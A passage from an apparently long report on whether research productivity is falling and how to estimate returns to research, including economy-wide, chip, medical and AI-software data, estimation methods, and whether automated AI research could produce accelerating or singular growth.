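|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | percentage growth in transistors per chip | fell 18-fold |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | percentage growth in yield | fell about 5 per cent a year |
| Cancers and heart disease | years of life saved | fell between 1.2-fold and 25-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | percentage growth in TFP | fell 41-fold |

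The chip figure comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That number grew by near 35 per cent a year throughout the period, but the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to sustain this growth. For the US economy, research effort rose about 23-fold while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Together, these changes give the 41-fold decline. At that rate, the economy must double its research effort every 13 years to sustain its growth rate.

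Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take from this work a returns ratio r of about 0.32 for the US economy. At that ratio, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise TFP by about 25 per cent.

Without feedback, m is 1 − β, or 1 − λ/r. If λ is 1, β is about 3.1 and m is about −2.1. If λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate much of one another's work, m is about −0.6. When m is negative, a fixed team makes less progress each year, even in absolute terms. With β = 3.1 and constant effort, TFP growth that starts at 1.5 per cent a year halves in about 22 years and halves again about 43 years later.

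However, falling research productivity doesn't always mean a low r. In the chip data, effort grew by about 6.7 per cent a year and transistor counts by 35 per cent, so r is about 5.2. With λ = 1, β is 0.19 and m is 0.81. A fixed team's percentage growth would still have declined, but far more slowly than in the economy as a whole.

The r of 5.2 for transistors isn't directly comparable to the r of 0.32 for TFP, because doubling the number of transistors is worth much less than doubling the economy's productivity. Whether chip research could accelerate by itself depends on r·s, where s is the pass-through from better chips to research effort. If better chips caused all the growth in research effort by raising sales, s was 6.7/35, or 0.19, and r·s was exactly 1. If some of that growth had other causes, s was smaller and r·s was below the threshold of 1.

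### Does the result depend on what counts as an idea?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each chip idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period.

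Both calculations describe the same curve. When β is between 0 and 1, as in the chip data, a fixed team adds more transistors each year than the year before, but the percentage increase shrinks. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why a constant percentage should be the benchmark. It is a good benchmark for the question of a singularity because constant percentage growth at fixed effort is exactly the case m = 1. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that ideas have no natural unit, and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper.

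Medicine is a harder case because it isn't clear how to measure progress. Life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years, so Bloom and colleagues measure its growth in years instead of percentages. Guzey and colleagues find this inconsistent, since crop yields also rise by a steady amount and Bloom and colleagues measure those in percentages. Guzey and colleagues calculate that between 1975 and 2006, the productivity of medical research fell 1.9-fold if progress means percentage growth in life expectancy, but rose 1.2-fold if each extra year of life takes exponentially more ideas than the last. The report's equation doesn't determine which scale is right, so the medical data are weak evidence about m.

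The critics also test how easily the chip result could be reversed. Bloom and colleagues find that effort rose only 8-fold if they exclude non-semiconductor research. Guzey and colleagues then add three assumptions of their own. The table gives the exponent m for each step, without feedback and with λ = 1.

| Adjustment, added to those above it | Rise in effort | m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18-fold | 0.81 |
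| Leave out research outside semiconductors | 8-fold | 0.86 |
| Half of semiconductor research now serves other uses | 4-fold | 0.91 |
| The average researcher has a quarter as many ideas as before | none | 1.00 |
| Older, more bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard | halved | 1.05 |

The four adjustments together bring m only slightly above 1, and all four are needed. The assumption about talent matters most. Guzey and colleagues support it by arguing that pay is a poor guide to ability, so dividing spending by wages doesn't correct for a loss of talent. Their example is Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, who earned about $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22 per cent more than the average man with a four-year degree.

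Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and think it implausible that the number of researchers needed to double the transistor count stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the number was the same in 1975 and 2005. The exercise shows that the size of β in chip research is uncertain, but only a very unlikely combination of errors would make β negative.

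Another criticism is that the case studies cover only individual technologies. Research on any one technology may slow down, as it presumably did for the wheel, while new technologies open up fields with easy discoveries. Nicholas Bloom said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. Answering that requires economy-wide data, so the argument again depends on TFP.

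### Is productivity a good measure of discovery?

TFP is a residual, so it reflects anything that changes output without changing the measured amounts of labour and capital, including recessions, regulation and how well an economy allocates its workers. US TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold, crop yields rose 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled. Guzey and colleagues conclude that TFP should never be used to measure innovation.

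The Italian and American examples show that TFP can move for years or decades for reasons unrelated to discovery, but they don't show that research productivity is constant. The 41-fold decline over 70 years would disappear only if the ratio of true innovation growth to measured TFP growth had risen 41-fold over that period. Free services such as Wikipedia add almost nothing to measured output, so some undercounting is very likely, but nobody has shown that it is anywhere near that large.

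Another possibility is that productivity doesn't grow exponentially. Philippon's *Additive Growth* holds that it rises by constant amounts, and Guzey and colleagues find that US TFP rose in a straight line from 1950 to 2014. Linear growth would lower the percentage growth rate over time, so the decline of recent decades would need no special explanation.

Linear and exponential growth are difficult to tell apart over a few decades. By one measure, US total factor productivity (TFP) rose 33 per cent between 1970 and 2019. A straight line and an exponential curve drawn between those two levels never differ by more than about 1 per cent, which is less than TFP fell between 1973 and 1982.

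If productivity growth were additive, the case for accelerating returns would be even weaker. Research effort multiplied, so if the yearly additions to productivity stayed the same, a fixed team would have made smaller and smaller additions, and m without feedback would be below 0. Bloom and colleagues similarly argue in their reply that if linear growth takes exponentially more research, exponential growth has certainly become harder to achieve.

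The critics don't defend Romer's model either. They quote a 2018 interview in which Romer agrees with Jones that something must offset the large increase in the number of researchers. He suggests that expanding research quickly may be costly, or that there may be a fishing-out effect, in which discoveries leave fewer easy ones to make. Only the fishing-out effect is a reason for β to be above zero. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that economists should rule out other explanations for the gap between research and productivity before they attribute it to the nature of ideas. If badly run institutions account for part of the gap, better ones could raise r without AI.

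### Counting papers and patents

Scientific papers provide a longer record than R&D spending. In 2021, the bibliometrician Lutz Bornmann and two colleagues estimated that the number of publications has grown by an average of 4.1 per cent a year over the history of modern science, doubling about every 17 years. An earlier count by Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz found that growth sped up in steps, from under 1 per cent a year before the middle of the eighteenth century to 8 or 9 per cent after the Second World War. But they counted only works that recent papers cite, so they missed old papers that scientists have forgotten.

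Even if the number of papers accelerated, the number of researchers did too. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, puts current growth in global research effort at less than 5 per cent a year, which is close to the long-run growth rate of papers. If each researcher writes about as many papers as before, the number of papers mostly reflects the number of researchers.

A count of papers also gives the same weight to the structure of DNA as to a minor correction. Scientists can split one result across several articles, and have good reason to when universities reward them for publishing more. Bloom and colleagues use the number of medical papers on a disease to measure research effort, and measure the results by death rates. The number of papers can therefore grow exponentially whether discoveries are getting easier to make, getting harder or staying the same.

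Patents are somewhat closer to a measure of useful ideas. For *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues built a 45-year record of patenting by every US firm. Their paper gives the strongest recent evidence against the usual reading of Bloom and colleagues. It separates how much research it takes to produce a patent from how much growth follows from the patent, two steps that the TFP figures combine.

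The average number of patents per unit of R&D has increased. The elasticity of patents to R&D (the percentage rise in patents that goes with a 1 per cent rise in research inputs) is flat or rising. When a firm's patents grow faster, its output per worker also tends to grow faster, and this relationship has been fairly steady. But the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined. Fort and colleagues conclude that innovation by firms still sustains growth about as well as it did four decades ago.

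A patent may not represent the same amount of invention as it once did, which would weaken the evidence from patent counts. Firms can file several patents on one product, or patent ideas they would previously have kept secret. The steady relationship between patents and productivity partly addresses this concern, because it should have weakened if patents had become mostly trivial. But that relationship comes from comparing firms' growth rates, and firms may patent more because they are growing for other reasons.

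If ideas are as easy to find as before, something else must be slowing growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains why the cause matters for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right that ideas are getting harder to find, the economy mainly needs more researchers, and AI could supply them. If the obstacle comes after invention, more researchers would raise growth less.

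The steps that r should include depend on how research leads to more research. If it does so only by raising the economy's output, r has to include every step from the laboratory to output, as the figure of 0.32 does. If inventions improve research directly, without first going through the market, r should include only the first step, and the patent data suggest that 0.32 is too low for that step. Neither result gives a value of r for AI software, which has to be measured separately.

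### How a whole economy can accelerate while research gets harder

Roodman calls the contradiction between declining research productivity and an accelerating world economy "somewhat more apparent than real". The economy can still accelerate if progress adds researchers faster than each one's productivity falls.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for this. Let output be Y = A·K^b, where K stands for all the inputs that a society can increase by reinvesting its output. These might be machines or, in Kremer's farming world, people. If K grows in proportion to output, then Y is proportional to A^(1/(1−b)). If research effort also grows in proportion to output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises it by 1/(1−b) per cent. This is the pass-through s, so the condition r·s > 1 becomes

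r + b > 1

With r = 0.32, acceleration requires b above 0.68, or a pass-through above about 3.1. Suppose b = 0.8, so s = 5, and let λ = 1 and β = 3.1. When technology doubles, research effort rises 32-fold, but ideas become much harder to find, so the percentage growth that each researcher produces falls to about a ninth of its earlier level. Technology's growth rate therefore rises almost fourfold.

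In Kremer's model, b is one minus land's share of output. If that share is one third, r·s is 0.96, just below the threshold. If it is one fifth, r·s is 1.6. The r of 0.32 comes from the twentieth-century United States, and there is no strong reason to expect the same value for ancient farming. Still, the calculation shows that past growth could have been hyperbolic even if research was getting steeply harder, provided that population rose strongly with output.

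Economic growth by itself no longer increases the number of human researchers. A country that becomes twice as rich also pays its scientists about twice as much, so doubling its research budget employs roughly the same number. The United States has increased its research effort since the 1930s mainly by moving a larger share of a growing workforce into research, and that share can't rise forever.

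## How can a feedback exponent be estimated from data?

Kremer and Roodman estimated the exponent m for the world economy by comparing growth rates with levels. Bloom and colleagues compared progress with research effort, which gives the returns ratio r. Researchers who study AI use both methods. They also fit the whole idea production function statistically, use data on company budgets, and suggest experiments, though most of these are still only proposals. All of these methods are hard to apply to AI because its record is short and its researchers, chips and algorithms have all been growing at the same time.

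### Comparing growth rates with levels

The most direct method needs only a dated series for A. Dividing the growth equation by A and taking logarithms gives

log(growth rate) = log k + (m − 1)·log A

Plotting the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of the level should give a straight line with slope m − 1. Kremer's figures for 1500 and 1960 give a slope of log 8/log 7.06, or 1.06, so m is about 2.06. With more than two points, a regression finds the line that fits best. Roodman improved on this by letting each random shock carry over into later years.

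An error in a level affects both sides of the equation, because every growth rate is calculated from two levels. If a historian overestimates the population in 1700, growth before that date looks too fast and growth after it looks too slow. The logarithm of the growth rate is also undefined for periods when A fell.

For AI, the bigger problem is that this method attributes all acceleration to A. Suppose there is no feedback and β is 0.5, so the true m is 0.5, but the number of researchers grows at a steady rate. Technology then settles into steady growth too. Its growth rate stays constant as its level rises, so the regression gives m = 1. If companies instead expand their research teams at an ever faster rate, the regression can give an m above 1, even though better technology did nothing to cause the expansion.

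In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) concludes that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback. In his basic model, more money or more researchers speed up progress without moving the threshold for amplification. A system just past the threshold amplifies its gains so slowly at first that an observer could mistake the result for ordinary acceleration. Regressing growth on levels therefore measures feedback only when outside inputs stay roughly constant. That assumption is reasonable for ancient farming, where land was fixed and the growing population was itself part of the feedback loop, but not for AI companies that keep buying more chips.

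### Comparing technology growth with effort growth

A second method uses data on research effort as well. On a balanced growth path, where every quantity grows at a constant rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, as in Jones's explanation of steady growth. If g_A and g_R are the growth rates of technology and effort, this means λ·g_R = β·g_A, or

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

One way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort. If technology grows by 40 per cent a year and effort by 25 per cent, r is 1.6. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods, calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates.

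Two growth rates give the ratio r = λ/β but can't identify λ and β separately. An r of 1.6 is consistent with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, or with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.25. If AI took over all the research on fixed hardware, m would be 1.3 in the first case and 1.15 in the second. Both are above 1, so the ratio is enough to tell whether progress would accelerate. But starting from growth of 40 per cent a year, the singularity would come in about 8 years in the first case and about 17 in the second.

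The formula can also give the wrong r if technology is not yet on a balanced growth path. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so the true r is 1.6. Effort has long grown by 5 per cent a year, so technology grows by 8 per cent. Then effort growth jumps to 25 per cent and stays there. Technology growth will eventually reach 40 per cent, but only slowly, because effort has to build up first. Over the first three years technology grows by an average of about 10 per cent a year, so the formula divides 10 by 25 and gives an r of 0.4. Over the first ten years the estimate is still below 0.7. The estimate approaches the true value more slowly when λ is small, and Erdil and colleagues likewise find that the method is least reliable then.

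This bias could matter for AI, where investment has risen quickly. Dividing the recent growth rate of technology by that of research effort could underestimate r because the additional research has not yet had its full effect. After growth in effort slows, the same calculation could overestimate r, because technology growth takes time to slow in response.

### What counts as effort, and what counts as progress

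The ratio also depends on which researchers are counted. For progress in computer chess, Erdil and colleagues note that one could make a case for counting either only the people who work on leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. When a field is new, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from almost nothing, and this faster growth gives a lower r for the same progress.

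Bloom and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they wanted to study the price of artificial light. The price has fallen enormously because of research on many things, including electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They could not work out how to add up all the relevant research, so they left the case out.

Progress is often no easier to measure. Estimates of TFP, for example, depend on how economists infer it from other statistics. In one estimate, China's TFP grew by 3.6 per cent a year from 1978 to 2004, but in another, which starts from a higher figure for output in 1978, it barely grew. With the same data on effort, the first estimate would give a positive r and the second an r near zero.

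Software efficiency also has to be inferred. Researchers can measure how much less computing power is needed each year to reach a chosen score on a benchmark, but the result applies only to that benchmark. Alternatively, they can fit a model that averages over many systems, which gives a single number but assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing power in every system. In practice, some improvements save a far larger proportion in large systems than in small ones.

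### Fitting the whole idea production function

To separate λ from β, a researcher can put the entire history of effort and technology into the idea production function. Dividing the function by A and taking logarithms gives a linear regression:

log(g_A) = log k + λ·log R − β·log A

The regression still fails on a balanced growth path, because log R and log A both rise in straight lines and any λ and β in the right ratio fit equally well. The data must include some departure from steady growth, such as a hiring freeze or a sudden increase in funding. If effort doubled overnight and λ were 0.8, the growth rate would immediately jump by 74 per cent, and the size of that jump would identify λ. The growth rate would then decline as the easier discoveries ran out, and the pace of the decline would identify β.

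Estimating the equation's three unknowns (k, λ and β) takes at least three intervals of data, which means four dated measurements of A. Estimating the amount of random noise takes at least one more measurement, and reliable estimates need far more data.

The linear regression works only if A never falls and the measurements are close together. Erdil and colleagues therefore propose fitting the equation's exact solution, with random shocks added:

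A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β·k·∫R^λ dt + random shocks

The integral adds up research effort between the two dates. Like Roodman, they then use maximum likelihood to find the parameters that make the observed history most probable. The shocks can include sudden jumps as well as small fluctuations. Jumps matter in software because efficiency can rise abruptly, as it did for the open-source chess program Stockfish when its developers introduced neural networks in 2020.

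Maximum likelihood makes the best use of plentiful data, but only if the model of the random shocks to research is right. One model gives each unit of research its own shock, so the shocks partly cancel out in a larger field, while another applies the same shock to all research done at the same time. Erdil and colleagues find that the choice between these models substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

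When data are scarce, a researcher can instead use Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible parameter values, called a prior, and give more weight to the values that fit the data. Unlike a simple ratio, the result shows how uncertain the estimate is, but it may depend heavily on the prior.

In the survey results summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Stockfish is the only case with frequent measurements of both progress and effort. Its developers record the gain in playing strength from each update, and the number of tests they run on proposed changes serves as the measure of effort. For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, the researchers had only an average growth rate of efficiency, so each of those estimates is a Bayesian update on a single data point. One growth rate can shift the estimate of r, but it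 leaves λ close to its prior value and can't show whether the equation fits.

Before using any measure of effort, a researcher should check that it improves the fit compared with assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). According to Erdil and colleagues, often no available measure passes this test. This means the data are too short or too noisy to show how much research contributes, not that research is useless. Such data can hardly determine the exact value of λ.

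Estimates from older regressions vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of λ between 0.10 and 0.85. Its estimates of 1 − β, which is the exponent m for research without feedback, run from 0.02 to 1.44. Taken literally, the highest figure would mean that a fixed number of researchers could produce a singularity without help from machines. One paper by Michael Porter and Scott Stern accounts for much of the range, with values from 0.02 to 1.19 depending on which flows of knowledge between countries the regression includes.

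Two reviews that combine many such estimates find weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas and fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that most of the studies share.

Many studies could make the mistake of treating research effort as independent of expected progress. Suppose a company hires more researchers whenever it sees a promising new method. Progress then speeds up partly because the method is good, but the regression counts that gain as an effect of the new staff, so the estimate of λ is too high. If companies instead add researchers when a problem turns out to be hard, large teams coincide with slow progress and the estimate is too low. A longer data series doesn't remove either bias.

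### Using budgets to combine people and chips

Counting researchers leaves out the computing power they use for experiments. A common way to include it is to write research effort as

R = L^(1−a)·C^a

Here L is research labour, C is computing power and a is the elasticity of research effort to computing power. Economists can estimate a from a company's accounts. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy chips until another dollar spent on chips adds as much research as another dollar spent on salaries. Under this formula, the share of its budget spent on computing power then equals a. Research effort grows at the rate (1−a)·g_L + a·g_C, and economists can use this rate in the formula for r.

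Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 80 per cent a year, the number of researchers by 40 per cent and computing power by 120 per cent. Counting only researchers gives an r of 2. If half the budget goes to computing power, effort grows by 80 per cent, and r is 1.

Leaving out computing power also affects the pass-through s. If AI did all the researchers' work on a fixed stock of chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency would double L but leave C unchanged. With a = 0.5, s would be 0.5 instead of 1. The product r·s would be 0.5, so the loop would fade, whereas counting only researchers would give 2 and make the loop appear to accelerate.

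Some omissions instead make the estimate of r too low. AI companies use ideas from universities, where the number of researchers and the supply of chips have probably grown more slowly than in the companies. Including academic research would therefore lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. The net error is hard to predict without data on both kinds of omission.

Budget shares give a reliable estimate only if the assumptions behind them hold. If a company can't get all the chips it wants, an additional chip is worth more than its price and the budget share understates a. Companies also buy chips in advance or to serve customers, and outsiders have trouble telling how many go to research. The share also equals a constant elasticity only under this formula. If people and chips can't easily replace each other, the elasticity changes as one becomes scarce, so a share from today's budget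 could be a poor estimate of the elasticity in a laboratory with millions of automated researchers.

Better data from AI companies would help in estimating the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models. They also ask for direct measures of how much AI contributes to research, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

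With such data, a researcher could calculate m from its parts instead of inferring it from a growth curve. In their framework, m is the sum of the strengths of all the routes by which better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if the direct effect of past progress on new discoveries is 0.5 and a route through more capable AI researchers adds 0.4, the total is 0.9. But if this estimate omits another route worth 0.15, perhaps through better training data, the true m is 1.05 and progress would accelerate.

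Data from one company can also miss feedback that passes between companies. Burtsev defines a reproduction number that compares the gain research gets from AI with the rate at which research gets harder. In the power-law model, this number equals r·s. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined number is 1.1. Burtsev argues for tracking these quantities over successive generations of AI systems, including how long each generation takes and how much of a potential gain is lost in testing and deployment.

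### What experiments could add

Anson Ho, one of the survey's authors, and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that further analysis of historical data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments. One proposal is to randomly assign different computing budgets to AI researchers and measure how much the researchers improve algorithms. Random assignment would keep the results from being skewed by companies giving the most chips to their most promising projects.

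If research teams with twice the computing power made 1.4 times as much progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to computing power would be about 0.5. An experiment that also varied team size would show how far additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. These effects are hard to separate in historical data because computing power and the number of researchers have usually grown together.

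Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, automated researchers could learn a lot from small experiments, and a fixed supply of chips would hold them back less. Another experiment would measure how much of the progress in software comes from better training data. If most of it does, faster work on algorithms alone would achieve less.

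Such experiments measure the effect of effort at one moment, so they are more useful for estimating λ than β. To estimate β, the experimenters would have to repeat the study as algorithms improved and measure how much harder the next improvement had become. A small trial can also miss duplication across a whole field, because ten teams might all find different improvements while ten thousand would often find the same ones. Testing whether an improvement works at the largest scale is also difficult, because it takes as much computing power as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much.

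### The exponent depends on the scale of measurement

Even perfect data wouldn't settle the value of m until researchers agreed on a scale for A. If A grows exponentially, then dA/dt = k·A and m is 1. The same progress can be measured by B, the natural logarithm of A, which rises by the same amount every year, so dB/dt = k and m is 0.

Chess ratings are a real example. An Elo rating measures a player's strength on a logarithmic scale, with a 400-point lead corresponding to ten-to-one odds of winning. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising tenfold every eight years. Ord therefore observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it is unclear whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially. Benchmarks for general AI capability have the same ambiguity.

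Accelerating growth is even more sensitive to the scale. If dA/dt = k·A^m, the logarithm follows

dB/dt = k·e^((m−1)·B)

This is no longer a power law, so B has no constant exponent. A researcher who fitted one anyway would get (m − 1)·B, which rises as B does. With m = 1.5 and A measured relative to a starting level of 1, this exponent rises above 1 when A reaches about 7.4, even though nothing about the underlying progress changes at that point.

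Erdil and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing the scale on which to measure A. The idea production function is appropriate if steady exponential growth in effort would eventually produce exponential growth in A. If effort grows exponentially and a chess rating rises only linearly, the right measure is the exponential of the rating. This rule excludes logarithms, but both A and its square satisfy it because both grow exponentially. Replacing A with its square doubles r and halves s.

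An estimate of r therefore has to be compared with a value of s for the same measure of progress. The threshold r = 1 applies only when s is 1, as it would be under full automation if A measured how efficiently AI systems run. As Epoch AI points out, its computer vision data measure training efficiency, and its data on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) measure how few attempts a system needs to learn a task. An r above 1 on either scale doesn't by itself imply a singularity.

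Taking the logarithm of A does not remove a true singularity. If A rises past every finite level before a certain date, so does log A, and vice versa. In the earlier example with m = 1.5 and a singularity in year 100, A reaches 10,000 in year 99, when its natural logarithm is only 9.2. Shortly before year 100, A reaches 100 million and its logarithm reaches 18.4. The logarithm grows much more slowly than A, but it also becomes infinite in year 100.

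Ord shows that if one measure has a finite-time singularity, so does any "similar" measure, meaning one that grows without limit if and only if the first does. But whether growth is super-exponential can depend on which of the similar measures is used. If A grows as the exponential of an exponential, for example, its logarithm grows only exponentially.

Measures with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, differ from measures without one. For such cases, Ord borrows the distinction in physics between singularities that come only from the choice of coordinates and those that don't. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates. The singularity at the centre remains under any choice of coordinates. Ord adds that even unlimited computing efficiency in AI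 might not help much with work that has no clear way to check the answers.

### How much progress it takes to detect acceleration

Suppose researchers agree on a scale and have an excellent record of discoveries. Li and colleagues calculate how many discoveries they would need to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. In this version of their model of randomly timed improvements, each discovery multiplies A by the same factor, 1 + h. If m is 1, the average waiting time never changes. If m is above 1, discoveries arrive faster as A rises. Each one raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

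ℓ = (m − 1)·log(1 + h)

where log is the natural logarithm. A single waiting time reveals very little, since a short wait may just be luck. But the expected difference between the two cases grows with every discovery. After k discoveries, the logarithms of the two arrival rates differ by k·ℓ. Adding up the squares of these differences over n discoveries gives roughly ℓ²·n³/3, and the square root of that sum is the number of standard deviations that separates the two cases in the best statistical test.

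The observer wants the same small chance of error in either direction. If z is the number of standard deviations that leaves this chance in one tail of a normal distribution, the two cases have to be 2z apart. Setting ℓ²·n³/3 equal to (2z)² gives

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3)·ℓ^(−2/3)

If m − 1 = 0.39 and each discovery improves A by 10 per cent, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or about 0.0372. For a 5 per cent chance of error, z is 1.645. The first factor is then 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so n is about 29. After that many discoveries, A has risen about fifteenfold. The formula becomes exact only when ℓ is very small, and Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30 discoveries, or a seventeenfold rise.

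The answer depends heavily on the size of each discovery. The table uses the exact results for m − 1 = 0.39 and a 5 per cent error. The last column gives the average time left before the singularity as a share of the average total time.

| Improvement per discovery | Discoveries needed | Rise in A | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 3.6-fold | 60 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 17-fold | 33 per cent |
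| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 9 per cent |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 1 per cent |

The observer could recognise the acceleration with most of the time still ahead if progress consists of many small steps, but if it comes in a few large steps, the evidence arrives almost too late to use. A smaller exponent also delays detection. With m − 1 = 0.1 and improvements of 10 per cent, the formula gives about 71 discoveries, by which time A has risen about 870-fold.

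Li and colleagues deliberately made the test as easy as possible. Their observer sees every discovery and its exact date, knows the initial arrival rate, and knows in advance how large ℓ would be if progress were accelerating. Acceleration either begins with the first discovery or never happens. The observer also decides only once, after a fixed number of discoveries. An observer who checked after every discovery would have many more chances of a false alarm, so they would need a stricter test.

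An observer who does not know the starting rate would need about 1.59 times as many discoveries, although Li and colleagues have not proved this figure. In the example with 10 per cent improvements, that means about 45 discoveries, which would raise A about 76-fold. If the observer knows only that ℓ might be above zero, no fixed number of discoveries guarantees a reliable answer, because ℓ could always be too small to detect.

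Real discoveries are also hard to count. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later, three of them were withdrawn because of a sign error. The measured arrival rate would depend on whether an observer counted manuscripts, families or only the results that mathematicians have checked.

The test also can't show whether AI caused an acceleration. The observer would still need data on how many chips and researchers companies had added.

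## What returns have been measured in software and AI research?

Published estimates of the returns ratio r for AI software mostly lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI systems did all the research and nothing else limited them, any value above 1 would make progress accelerate. However, the evidence is thin, because most of the estimates come from a single average growth rate and several share the same data. In the best-measured case, a chess program, r is about 0.8. The estimates also assume that a fixed supply of chips wouldn't hold automated researchers back, and one plausible correction for this brings all the central estimates for AI below 1.

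Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example of what r measures. An AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the pair need two months, the same time as the first doubling took. Progress speeds up if it takes only three papers, which they finish in a month and a half, and slows down if it takes six, which they finish in three months.

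If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7 and the singularity comes after eight months. If each takes three times as many, r is about 0.6 and there is no singularity.

### The estimates

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software in 2024. Ho and Whitfill re-examined two of them in 2025 and added language models. Forethought made a rough estimate for algorithms in general.

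| Domain | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program Stockfish, 2013–2024 | computing time for a given playing strength | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | training efficiency, doubling every 9 months | authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | attempts needed to learn a task, halving every 11 months | authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
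| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | efficiency, doubling every 2 years | authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | efficiency, doubling every 6.3 years | authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision and reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill | average growth in efficiency | publications | at least 1.2 | 0.73–2.09 and 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | average growth in training efficiency | publications | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |
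| Algorithms in general, about 1970–2014 | efficiency on large problems, up 28 per cent a year | programming jobs and computer science degrees | about 4 | none given |

The interval for Stockfish is calculated from its standard error of 0.15. SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and linear programming finds the best choice under linear constraints.

The two highest figures are among the least reliable. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of the doubling time for SAT solvers, so they inferred it from the two-year doubling of Moore's law and a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Forethought advises readers to take its figure for algorithms in general with an "especially large grain of salt".

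Even the lowest estimate, for chess, is well above the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues obtain for the US economy. Software research therefore seems to run into diminishing returns more slowly than research in general, but this comparison doesn't show whether r is above 1.

### The best data give a value below 1

Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's recorded gains in playing strength into computing time. A gain of about 99 Elo points is equivalent to doubling the program's computing time. This gave them 255 measurements of progress to compare with the number of tests run each day.

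Their best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so doubling the number of tests would make progress about 31 per cent faster at first. If research on AI followed the same pattern and AI did all of it on fixed hardware, m would be about 0.92. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 6 per cent longer than the one before, so progress would slow gradually.

If Erdil and colleagues had simply divided the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55 per cent a year) by that of the number of tests (23 per cent a year), they would have got an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. At the fitted value, effort growing by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year in the long run. According to the fitted model, Stockfish improved faster than this because its developers had not yet used up the easier gains.

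The evidence that testing affects progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues consider it weaker than they would like. They did not correct for the possibility that developers ran more tests when ideas looked promising. The number of tests is also closer to a measure of computing power than of researchers' labour. Chess is therefore only a rough guide to what a larger workforce could achieve in AI.

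### Estimates from a single growth rate

For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one growth rate to update their prior for r with. The prior had a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range of 0.03–37.5. For computer vision, the update narrowed that range to 0.82–2.42.

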